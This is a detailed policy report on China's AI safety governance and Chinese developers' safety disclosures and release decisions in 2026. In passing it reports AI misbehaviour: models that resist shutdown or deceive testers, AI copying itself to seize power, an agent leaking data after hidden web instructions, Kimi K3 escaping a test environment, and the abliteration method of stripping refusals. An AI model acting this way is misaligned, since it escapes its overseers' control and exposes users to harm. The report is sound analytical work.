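| Scenario | Future AI copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Self-improvement already under way; models that resist shutdown or deceive testers |
| Place in the text | Last of 26 risks, under ethics | A governing principle and the top of an appendix on trustworthy AI | Preface, governing principle, and flaws in models |
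| Response | Emergency controls for AI in sensitive sectors | Circuit breakers, one-click control, final decisions by humans | Laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response; an appendix on managing agents |

The general response in version 3.0 has political backing. The Politburo's April 2025 study session also called for monitoring, warning and emergency response, and the principle ends with keeping AI under human control at all times, a phrase Xi Jinping also uses. But version 3.0 does not specify who would do the monitoring or what they would do if they found something. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), thinks neither China nor the United States is prepared for a real loss-of-control incident.

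### Weapons

The framework has also covered the misuse of AI to make weapons since version 1.0, in which TC260 warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, produce, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Western developers describe the danger in nearly the same way, but TC260 set no threshold for it. It proposed keeping sensitive weapons data out of training sets, removing features that people might abuse, and tracing who uses AI systems and for what.

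Version 2.0 describes the problem at greater length. Sheehan and Singer regard it as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that models inevitably pick up dangerous knowledge in training. Version 2.0 warns that extremists and terrorists could obtain this knowledge through retrieval, where a model looks up documents while it answers a question. But one of the main countermeasures Sheehan and Singer cite, keeping weapons data out of training, was in version 1.0 in almost the same words, and it does not address retrieval.

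Version 3.0 puts cyberattacks in their own category. TC260 describes attackers who instruct an AI system in ordinary language and leave it to carry out a complex attack, and network defences that fail because they rely on fixed rules. The category also includes cases in which an agent with a legitimate task decides to break into a system without being told to. Such an attack is a loss of control as well, so the category covers more than threats from criminals and foreign enemies.

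### Open models

Version 1.0 presented open release mainly as a way to reduce risk. TC260 counted foreign export restrictions among the risks to AI safety because they could cut off supplies of chips and software, and it recommended sharing AI technology under open-source terms to make the supply chain more secure. It recognised that flaws in a base model could spread to models that others build on it, but did not connect this risk to open weights.

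Version 2.0, drafted after DeepSeek's R1 had made Chinese open models famous, explicitly described the danger that criminals would retrain open models. The only countermeasure it proposed was to better assess flaws that spread from one model to another, a response that Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

Version 3.0 describes the problem more precisely. TC260 explains that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. But it first lists the weaknesses of closed models: their safety rules are opaque, outsiders can hardly audit them, and users cannot adjust them. This list is fair, and it also suits a country whose leading developers publish their weights. For catastrophic risk, however, the weaknesses of open models are more serious, because a user who deletes a safeguard loses any protection it gave against making a pathogen,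 whereas a safeguard that outsiders cannot inspect may still work.

Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, have gone further than the framework. They propose a permanent centre for assessing open models, with three risk levels based on what a model can do and how widely it could spread. According to Concordia AI, they believe that open models don't urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in capability could quickly change this.

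### Rules for agents

Chinese authorities have been most specific about agents, starting with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread rapidly in early 2026 and that Chinese users nicknamed "the lobster". According to Concordia AI, the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database in February of security risks in some versions, and in March the computer emergency centre warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". AIIA, the industry group behind the December 2024 Commitments, had already persuaded 13 companies to sign separate promises on agents.

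TC260 then took a more systematic approach in a 90-page report on agents, summarised in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, another issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. The report identifies 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. Most of the threats are practical, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The report also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI takes as a sign of some concern about loss of control.

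In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued joint guidelines for AI agents. Developers are to improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour, intervene while it is happening and recover afterwards, and users should have the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. According to Reuters, the guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Given the other risks on that list, the phrase probably refers to an agent that goes wrong during a task, for example by deleting files it should have left alone, and not to AI that takes power from humanity.

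The measures can still be useful against both, because a company that can stop an agent from deleting a customer's files has at least some of the tools it would need to stop one from copying itself. Wang describes the change this year as a move from regulating what AI says to regulating what it does. If she is right, CAC has begun to build capacity in an area where its experience as a censor helps only to a limited extent.

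### The working group on AI safety

On 20 March 2026 TC260 set up a working group for AI safety, WG9. Until then, a group on emerging technologies had covered AI safety alongside subjects such as quantum computing. WG9 is chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-wrote the framework that sets red and yellow lines. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for exploring ways countries could recognise one another's test results. Concordia AI, the framework's other author, has since joined WG9, so both organisations could now use the group to propose their thresholds as national standards.

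The priorities that TC260 published for 2026 are more ordinary:

- grading AI applications by risk;
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is;
- services that imitate human companions;
- agents;
- guardrails;
- data security and personal information.

Work on agents and guardrails could cover catastrophic risk, but no item is specifically about biological weapons or loss of control. Zhou's appointment gives influence over the standards to someone who takes frontier risks seriously, but it does not show that the committee shares those priorities.

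Official testing is similar. In February CAICT added a frontier category to its safety benchmark, with tests for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. This was a change from 2025, when the results it published covered only coding models and false output. But the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would publish results from the frontier tests. The national benchmark begun in July 2026 targets more ordinary problems.

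When version 3.0 came out, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at CAC's data and technology centre, said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacked regular professional tests of guardrails and tests for contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties check the results and regulators carry out spot checks. This system would be stricter than the voluntary arrangements of most Western developers if CAC applied it to dangerous capabilities, but the gaps Wang listed suggest that regulators are still working on more basic problems.

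### Plans for a law

A law could turn some of this guidance into obligations. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. This is an early stage, and he did not commit the government to a bill.

Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have offered drafts. The group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build products, to monitor and assess "extreme safety risks" and prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law also want legal rules for extreme risks, including emergency procedures and accountability. A 13-page draft from Nanjing University would set out only basic principles and leave the details to later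 regulations.

It is unclear whether any of these will become law. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued that the conditions for a unified AI law "are not ripe" and that a comprehensive statute would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. That month, CAC completed binding rules on AI companions that ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for users under 14. So far, Chinese regulators have mostly addressed social and political harms through binding rules and catastrophic harms through guidance.

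### Evidence that catastrophe is not the priority

All three versions of the framework warn of risks but also commit to growth. In version 3.0, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing risks the "starting point" of its work. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that Beijing gave more weight to development than to risk in both words and practice.

CAICT was more explicit in a November 2025 report, which gave loss of control a medium-to-low ranking. The ranking reflected timing as well as importance, and CAICT added loss of control to its benchmark three months later. Still, a testing body with limited staff will probably start with the risks it ranks highest. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a similar attitude among policymakers, who largely see AI as powerful but governable.

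A day before version 3.0 appeared, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in the government magazine *中国网信*. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, gives Chen's six risks in order:

1. threats to political security, including rumours and propaganda that hostile forces produce cheaply with AI;
2. more powerful cyberattacks;
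3. spying and leaks of secrets;
4. foreign monopolies that hold back other countries' technology;
5. disruption of social governance;
6. changes in warfare.

Chen lists six risks, and loss of control is not among them. The first is to political security, where Chen warns that foreign propaganda directly threatens China's political system and ideology. The second is closer to Western concerns. Chen cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that attackers can find software flaws in bulk and link them into complete attacks, seriously endangering China's critical infrastructure. But both models are American, and Chen fears that someone will use them against China. A minister with this fear might want better defences and faster progress by Chinese developers, without necessarily wanting limits on Chinese models.

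Chen runs an intelligence service, whose job is to look for spies and hostile propaganda, so the order of the essay doesn't establish the whole government's priorities. Other official sources have emphasized extinction more. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the *Qiushi* article does not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

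### One word for both concerns

Chinese officials can address the fears expressed by Chen and in *Qiushi* in one policy because both concern *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". The framework's title, 人工智能安全治理框架, could equally be translated as "AI Security Governance Framework". TC260's official English translation of version 1.0 is inconsistent. Its recommendation on educating the public refers to "AI safety education" in the main text and "AI safety and security education" in the summary table.

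As a result, TC260 could list threats to "ideological security", foreign export restrictions and AI that seizes power as the same general kind of risk. WG9's leadership is similarly varied. Zhou's four vice-chairs come from the computer emergency centre, CAICT, a research institute of the police ministry and a centre that evaluates the security of information technology. Each institution can support work on *anquan* for its own reasons, and a scientist who worries about extinction can get a paragraph into an official document without first persuading the censors that extinction risk matters more than political content.

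The two concerns also overlap in substance because, as Sheehan and Singer point out, AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's control. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote in a commentary on CAC's website that version 2.0 protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. The party believes social stability depends on its own rule, so it sees these aims as connected. Open weights threaten all of them, since someone who strips the safeguards from a model can remove both its political censorship and its refusal to discuss pathogens.

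In other cases the two meanings lead to different decisions. If a foreign safety institute could test a Chinese model before release, it might find a dangerous flaw, which would serve *anquan* in the sense of preventing a catastrophe. But an official who shares Chen's worries about espionage would see the access itself as a threat to *anquan*.

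## How much safety testing Chinese developers have published

A Chinese developer has to test a chatbot's answers and let regulators check them before it opens the service to the public, but outsiders rarely see any results. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 of them. Seven of the nine companies had signed the December 2024 Commitments, which include a promise to test models before release but no promise to publish the results.

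### The SemiAnalysis count

The nine companies were Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai, and the count ended on 15 September 2026. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (SecurityLab, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, says that SemiAnalysis accepted a result only if it was a specific finding about a particular version of a model. The finding could concern harmful answers, resistance to tricks that get around the model's restrictions, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities.

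The totals divide the releases as follows.

| Safety disclosure | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Result matched to a model, date unclear | 6 | 0.7% |
| Some disclosure, but no result matched to a model | 13 | 1.5% |
| None found | 813 | 94.9% |

The figures of six and 13 come from subtraction, so their labels are partly guesswork. China Economic Review reports 31 releases with a matched result, nine of them published by launch, and SecurityLab reports that 16 came later. SemiAnalysis perhaps could not date the remaining six. The 13 are the releases in neither the group of 31 nor the group of 813. Their developers may have described safety training without giving any scores, or given one score for a whole family of models. Counting all 13 as published tests would raise the share only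 from 3.6% to 5.1%.

The 16 late results appeared a median of 42 days after launch, and the slowest took 349 days. The companies may have finished testing before launch and written up the results afterwards, but outsiders couldn't question the results while the companies could still reconsider the launch. This matters most for open-weight models, because thousands of people can download a model in six weeks and the developer can't recall those copies.

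Few of the results were closely related to catastrophic risk. Only four of the nine available at launch described how safely the model behaved. SemiAnalysis found only three documents with tests of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, came closest to a proper evaluation of these abilities.

### How far to trust the percentage

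SemiAnalysis counted only the safety testing that companies published. Companies could have tested any of the 813 models privately, and they certainly tested many of them, because registration requires a safety assessment, though it mostly covers what the model says. The count therefore shows that outsiders have almost nothing to check, but not that Chinese companies release 95% of their models untested.

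The percentage also gives a minor update the same weight as a flagship model. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, far more than the important models any of them has made. If a developer releases one model in eight sizes and publishes results only for the largest, it scores 12.5%, although it has arguably tested the one that matters most.

In a rough calculation, if one release in ten was a flagship (about 86 in total) and all 31 published results were for flagships, 36% of flagships would have a published result and about 10% would have had one at launch. The launch-day figure is poor even though these assumptions are generous to the companies.

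SemiAnalysis's figures for reasoning models, which are usually among a company's more capable releases, are consistent with this. About 7% of them had a published result, roughly twice the rate for all releases. Since Chinese companies began releasing reasoning models only in late 2024, the higher rate may also mean that disclosure has improved a little. A single total for nearly six years isn't enough to show whether it has. The total includes models from 2021, when hardly any developer in any country published tests for dangerous abilities, and the nine launch-day results could all come from one or two companies.

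The largest gap in the evidence is that no Western count made in the same way is publicly known. Western companies also release small models, variants and updates, so Google, Meta and Mistral may score well below 100% too. Until someone does that count, the 3.6% figure measures how little Chinese companies publish but can't be used to compare them with their Western rivals.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

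The Future of Life Institute compares developers directly in its index, though it grades companies rather than individual releases. In July 2025 it gave both Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek failing grades. Their grades rose in December and fell in July 2026.

| | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Best of any company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, December 2025 | D | D- | D | C+ |
| Overall, July 2026 | D- | D- | F | C+ |
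| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |

The last six rows are grades from the July 2026 edition. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators from company documents, research papers, outside benchmarks and news reports, and sent each company a survey. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer. Seven experts then graded the areas they knew best against fixed standards, with no set weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The panel included Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

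Small changes in grades between editions deserve little attention. For 2026 the institute added indicators on major safety incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. Either change could have moved a grade even if a company did nothing differently. DeepSeek's fall from D to F may be an example. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose which companies to include in April, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of the company's sustained investment.

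The grades for risk assessment are the most relevant here because they cover tests for dangerous capabilities and outside checks of those tests. All three Chinese companies and France's Mistral failed, and xAI received a D-. The reviewers found little of substance to assess at these companies, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had documented evaluations, outside testers and rewards for people who report flaws. Those three American companies are well ahead, Meta is some way behind them, and the rest of the field publishes very little wherever it is based, so the divide doesn't seem to be simply between China and the West.

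None of the nine companies, including the leaders, had run a human uplift trial on the model that the institute examined. In such a trial, some volunteers attempt part of a dangerous task with the model's help and others attempt it without. This is the most direct way to find out whether the model makes a difference. The reviewers also found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

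### Does the index only measure disclosure?

The institute scores what companies say about themselves, so a company that tests carefully and publishes nothing gets the same F for risk assessment as one that doesn't test. The institute writes that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

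The objection applies more strongly to Chinese companies. American developers tend to explain their safety work in public documents, while Chinese developers deal mainly with regulators. The institute therefore gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law and acknowledged that China's rules may partly explain why companies there make fewer voluntary promises. The summary could also have raised the Chinese companies' grades. According to the institute, those grades mostly reflect the rules the companies must follow rather than their own initiative on safety.

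The grades for current harms are a partial check, because they draw heavily on benchmarks that outsiders run. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C-, which was much better than their risk assessment grades and above Meta's D- and the failing grades of xAI and Mistral. The reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than expected and credited the company with openly disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave. They also thought Alibaba had properly handled an incident in which its AI acted without permission. So at least two Chinese companies' models behave better than their published safety testing suggests. But these benchmarks mostly measure refusals, honesty and similar behaviour, and good scores don't show how much a model could help a capable attacker who has removed its safeguards.

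Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures openness more generally, including what companies reveal about training data, computing power and the use of their models. In the December 2025 edition, DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100 and Alibaba 26. Both were below the average of about 41, but so were OpenAI at 35, Meta at 31 and xAI at 14. DeepSeek was about as open as OpenAI overall, yet far behind it on risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index. DeepSeek publishes a good deal about how it builds its models and could have published more about their dangers, so general secrecy is a weak explanation for the missing safety tests.

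The institute's evidence predates the staged releases and the system card (a document on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards) that Chinese developers produced later in 2026.

### DeepSeek's private evaluations

In September 2025 the *South China Morning Post*, citing one unnamed person, reported that DeepSeek had tested its own models for frontier risks, particularly whether they could copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek did not publish the results, and it was unclear which models it had tested or when.

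If the report is right, DeepSeek's testing is a good example of what SemiAnalysis's count misses. It is also mild evidence of sincere concern, because a test that nobody hears about does little for a company's reputation. The leak weakens that evidence, since the source may have wanted DeepSeek to look responsible, and a leak without results lets a company take credit for testing without the risk of showing a bad score. On the yardstick, DeepSeek had set up a procedure but had not published the results. Outsiders could not tell whether the tests were any good, or whether DeepSeek would have held back a model that did badly.

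In July 2025, companies disclosed their practices under the December 2024 Commitments, but they described teams and procedures more than test results for particular models.

### CAICT's anonymous results

CAICT, by contrast, publishes results but usually doesn't say whose they are. Its July 2025 tests covered 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI notes that CAICT made most of the results anonymous, but the totals still reveal something about the developers. CAICT put four models in its two safer classes and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. Even if all four safer models were Alibaba's, at least five of its nine must have been medium or high risk. Alibaba can account for at most nine of the 11 riskier models, so at least two of the six from Zhipu and DeepSeek were also medium or high risk. The totals don't show who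 made the two high-risk models, which is what a customer would most want to know.

These classes don't correspond to the red, yellow and green zones of the Shanghai framework. CAICT was testing models that write code, and a high-risk rating in that test doesn't mean CAICT found that a model could help cause mass harm.

CAICT's tests had moved away from catastrophic risk by then. According to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, a review of three Chinese safety benchmarks, the first CAICT round in April 2024 included questions about a model's appetite for power and hostility to humanity. By the end of that year, CAICT was testing 16 models against attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into text the model reads. The first round of 2025 covered only hallucination, or false output. CAICT did not return to questions like those of April 2024 until it added a frontier category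 in February 2026.

CAICT was still the most reliable publisher of the three. Another of the benchmarks, SuperCLUE-Safety, had not tested a new batch of models for about a year and a half. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* describes a CAICT test in which all 15 models produced false output more than 10% of the time. CAICT is evidently willing to publish bad news about Chinese AI as a whole but reluctant to embarrass particular companies, which is understandable because it needs them to volunteer for its tests.

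In the second quarter of 2026, CAICT tested AI agents similar to OpenClaw, and ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)* summarises the results. What the agents said was mostly safe, apart from some false output, but they behaved harmfully at high rates in other areas. Developers appear to have become good at controlling what their agents say, which is the part of safety the state has inspected longest.

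### Why companies publish so little

China's rules give developers little reason to publish their safety testing. They push companies to satisfy the regulator about content. The Future of Life Institute lists the penalties as fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service, removal from app stores and, in some cases, prison. The national standard for testing a chatbot's content is formally voluntary, but developers have to follow it in practice because regulators use it to decide whether a company has met its legal duties.

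None of this applies to tests for biological weapons or loss of control. The institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly covers frontier risks, and version 3.0 of the government's framework later set no compulsory thresholds for the most powerful models. A thorough biology evaluation doesn't get a developer faster approval, and publishing a worrying result could only cause it trouble. Developers also gain nothing from publishing good results on the content tests, because the regulator has already seen what it needs.

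Government policy also rewards speed. SecurityLab mentions a state plan for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. SemiAnalysis concluded from the mix of rules and targets that China's safety policy restrains services already in use more than it slows the development or release of frontier models. The count of company disclosures only partly supports this conclusion, because it doesn't measure whether tests delayed anything. The gap in the rules is better evidence for it.

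The institute connects Western developers' fuller safety frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. California's SB 53, for example, already requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Some of the difference in disclosure therefore comes from differences in law, so not all of it reflects how sincere developers are. But law can't explain everything, since Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, before any of these laws required it. No Chinese company did the same, although the registration rules didn't prevent it.

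Several people whom Graylin and colleagues met in China in July 2026 blamed American export controls on advanced chips, which they said leave Chinese developers with less computing power for testing and evaluation. This is plausible for large experiments, such as retraining a model to see how dangerous it could become. But the argument also suits people who want the controls lifted, and it doesn't explain why companies haven't published results from tests they have already run, since that would take no more computing power.

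Stock market listings haven't filled the gap so far. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they have to tell investors about material risks to their businesses. That duty covers matters such as lawsuits, regulation and product misuse where they could cost shareholders money, but it does not require the companies to publish each model's score on a test of hazardous biology. A catastrophe would harm other people far more than shareholders, so disclosure designed to protect investors is a poor substitute for safety testing.

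Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index harshly criticized companies that leave safety to the state, calling this "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. It is also a sensible business strategy for a company in Z.ai's or DeepSeek's position, as long as the state's requirements mainly concern content. There were signs of change by the end of 2026. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column from 1 December, Thorbecke (2026) argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

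## Release decisions at Z.ai, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba in 2026

In the second half of 2026, Z.ai, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba each changed how they trained or released a leading model. The first three gave safety as a reason. Before then, Chinese developers had rarely published even safety test results, so these decisions are the best evidence so far of whether they would give anything up for safety.

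| Model | Date | Stated risk | Change | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 14–28 August | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Weights held back for two weeks while security partners tested the model | The dates, the licence and the model's abilities, but not the review |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October | Cyberattacks | Security-related data removed from training | The model's abilities once its weights are out, but not the comparison version |
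| Tencent's Hy4 | 4 November | Cyberattacks and harmful biological research | Less cybersecurity data in training; an 81-page system card | What the card reports, but not the training data |
| Alibaba's latest flagship | Autumn | No safety reason known for keeping the stronger version closed | New guardrails; the stronger version kept closed | Little beyond the absence of weights |

### What a developer can still control

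Filters and account bans on a developer's own service don't apply to downloaded copies of an open model. The developer may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo that training. One common method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and suppresses it. Britain's AI Security Institute warns that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

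A developer that publishes weights therefore has the most influence over what the model learns and when people can download it. Moonshot and Tencent changed what their models learned, and Z.ai changed when people could download its model.

### Z.ai: from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI, the American testing centre, examined it three weeks later in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its release, and that its hacking skills were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February.

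GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on whether a request stated a malicious purpose. CAISI sent it 30 openly malicious requests, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known tricks to get around its restrictions. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that required building a working attack on a software flaw, without an openly malicious purpose. It refused none of these, so a criminal could get the same help by leaving out the purpose.

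GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions in more detail and much more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could help someone make a pathogen. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers face. This is a fair comparison of what the public can get from each model, but less fair for judging how well the companies trained their models to refuse, because Z.ai may filter requests on its own service.

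Z.ai had published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking abilities or safeguards. It was more open about GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Selected security partners would use the model first, in controlled environments.

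In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the last stage of training. Axios reports that the company had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities, so the gain was partly intended. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the surprise was the model's progress in turning flaws into working attacks, and Z.ai's own results show this difference between finding flaws and exploiting them.

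| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best American model in Z.ai's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws (%) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench: building attacks on known flaws (%) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved out of 869, with six hours for each | 39 | 130 | 293 |

These figures are probably about right, because Z.ai's results for other models are close to those of government testers. On ExploitBench, Z.ai gave Anthropic's Opus 4.8 a score of 40.0 and CAISI gave it 38.1. CAISI also gave a score of 57.2 to Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of the Anthropic model that had worried security officials since the spring. By the end of August, anyone with enough hardware could download a Chinese model that scored almost as well as Mythos Preview on this test. Two weeks later, China's minister of state security called Mythos a danger to the country's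 infrastructure.

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, as promised. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) quotes Li Zixuan, a Z.ai executive, as saying that the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cyber abilities. The model card does not include the results. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved, but finds it significant that a company known for fast releases delayed at all.

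Z.ai set the end date of the two-week review before it had produced any results, so the review looks more like a head start for defenders than a test the model could fail. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The head start is still useful because two weeks is enough to fix some of these flaws, though not for every organisation to install the fixes.

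The delay probably did Z.ai little commercial harm. The weights are free, and according to DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai offered subscriptions and paid access through its own service before publishing them. It could therefore earn money from GLM-5.3 while no other host could offer the model. The delay was also not especially long, since Moonshot had planned an 11-day gap between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights. The main risk was that developers would meanwhile choose Kimi K3, which was already free to download and matched GLM-5.3's score of 60 on an independent index of general ability.

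Z.ai also added an unusual condition to the licence. A company that sells access to AI models and has more than $10 billion in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. The condition could lead large cloud providers to put proper safeguards around the model, but it won't stop criminals, who would ignore the licence. It also gives Z.ai bargaining power over the companies most able to take its customers, which may be the main reason Z.ai added it.

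The model card listed 410,074 downloads in a month. Cornelißen calculates that even the most heavily compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can handle. Casual users therefore can't run it on their own machines, but a well-funded criminal group can rent the hardware.

### Moonshot: from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it together and found its hacking abilities significantly below those of the most recent frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest comparison models did so in an average of 20. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these tasks. The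 Straits Times reports that in August K3 bypassed the limits of a test environment at the British institute.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was considerably better at hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related material in the data used midway through training and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. Maier (2026) says in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, but this is only partly true because the reinforcement learning included security tasks. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

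Moonshot then measured the effect of the removal with an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the model's choice. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released version solved 81.0%. The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the released model could still attack most of the targets and still did better than K3.

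Removing data is among the more durable safeguards for an open model. The effect was small, probably because finding a flaw in a program depends largely on understanding code, an ability Moonshot wanted to keep. Someone with enough computing power could also put security tasks back into the training.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports the company's principle of not publishing the weights of a model whose hacking abilities exceed those of any existing model. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro meets this standard because it remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The limit rises whenever another company releases a stronger model, whereas a red line in the Shanghai framework would stay fixed. The principle also counts an open model as no more dangerous than a closed one with the same abilities, although a closed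 model's developer can cut off an attacker's access.

The burden on Moonshot is hard to estimate. The removal made K3.1 Pro less useful to security companies, and the comparison required training a second version. The damage to ordinary coding seems small. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computer tasks, against 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot made the model available in its products on the day of the announcement and promised the weights by 4 November. K3 had the same 11-day gap, so the delay was probably normal practice and not a safety measure.

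Moonshot also had reason to repair its reputation, because after K3's launch the American science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused it of training the model on the outputs of an Anthropic model and of using export-controlled chips. But a company interested only in its image could have announced that it had removed the data and left out the 81% figure. Of the four cases, this is the strongest evidence that a Chinese developer accepted a weaker product for a safety reason, because Moonshot altered the model and published a measurement showing how limited the change was.

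### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent announced Hy4 on 4 November and promised to publish its weights and system cards within days. The announcement, *Tencent Launches Hy4* (2026), emphasised cybersecurity and biological safety. Chang (2026), in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*, reports that Tencent had limited the cybersecurity data used in training to reduce the risk of the model being misused for cyberattacks and harmful biological research. Limiting cybersecurity data would do little to reduce the biological risk, which presumably needed other measures.

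Tencent's system card ran to 81 pages. Thorbecke writes that it was the first from a major Chinese AI company to include independent third-party evaluations of frontier risks, but doesn't name the evaluators or report their results. Outside evaluation is valuable if the testers can examine the model before release, choose their own methods and publish what they find, but much less so if the company selects which results go into the card. Tencent still gave critics far more to examine than Chinese developers usually do at launch, and it had to pay for the tests or at least cooperate with them.

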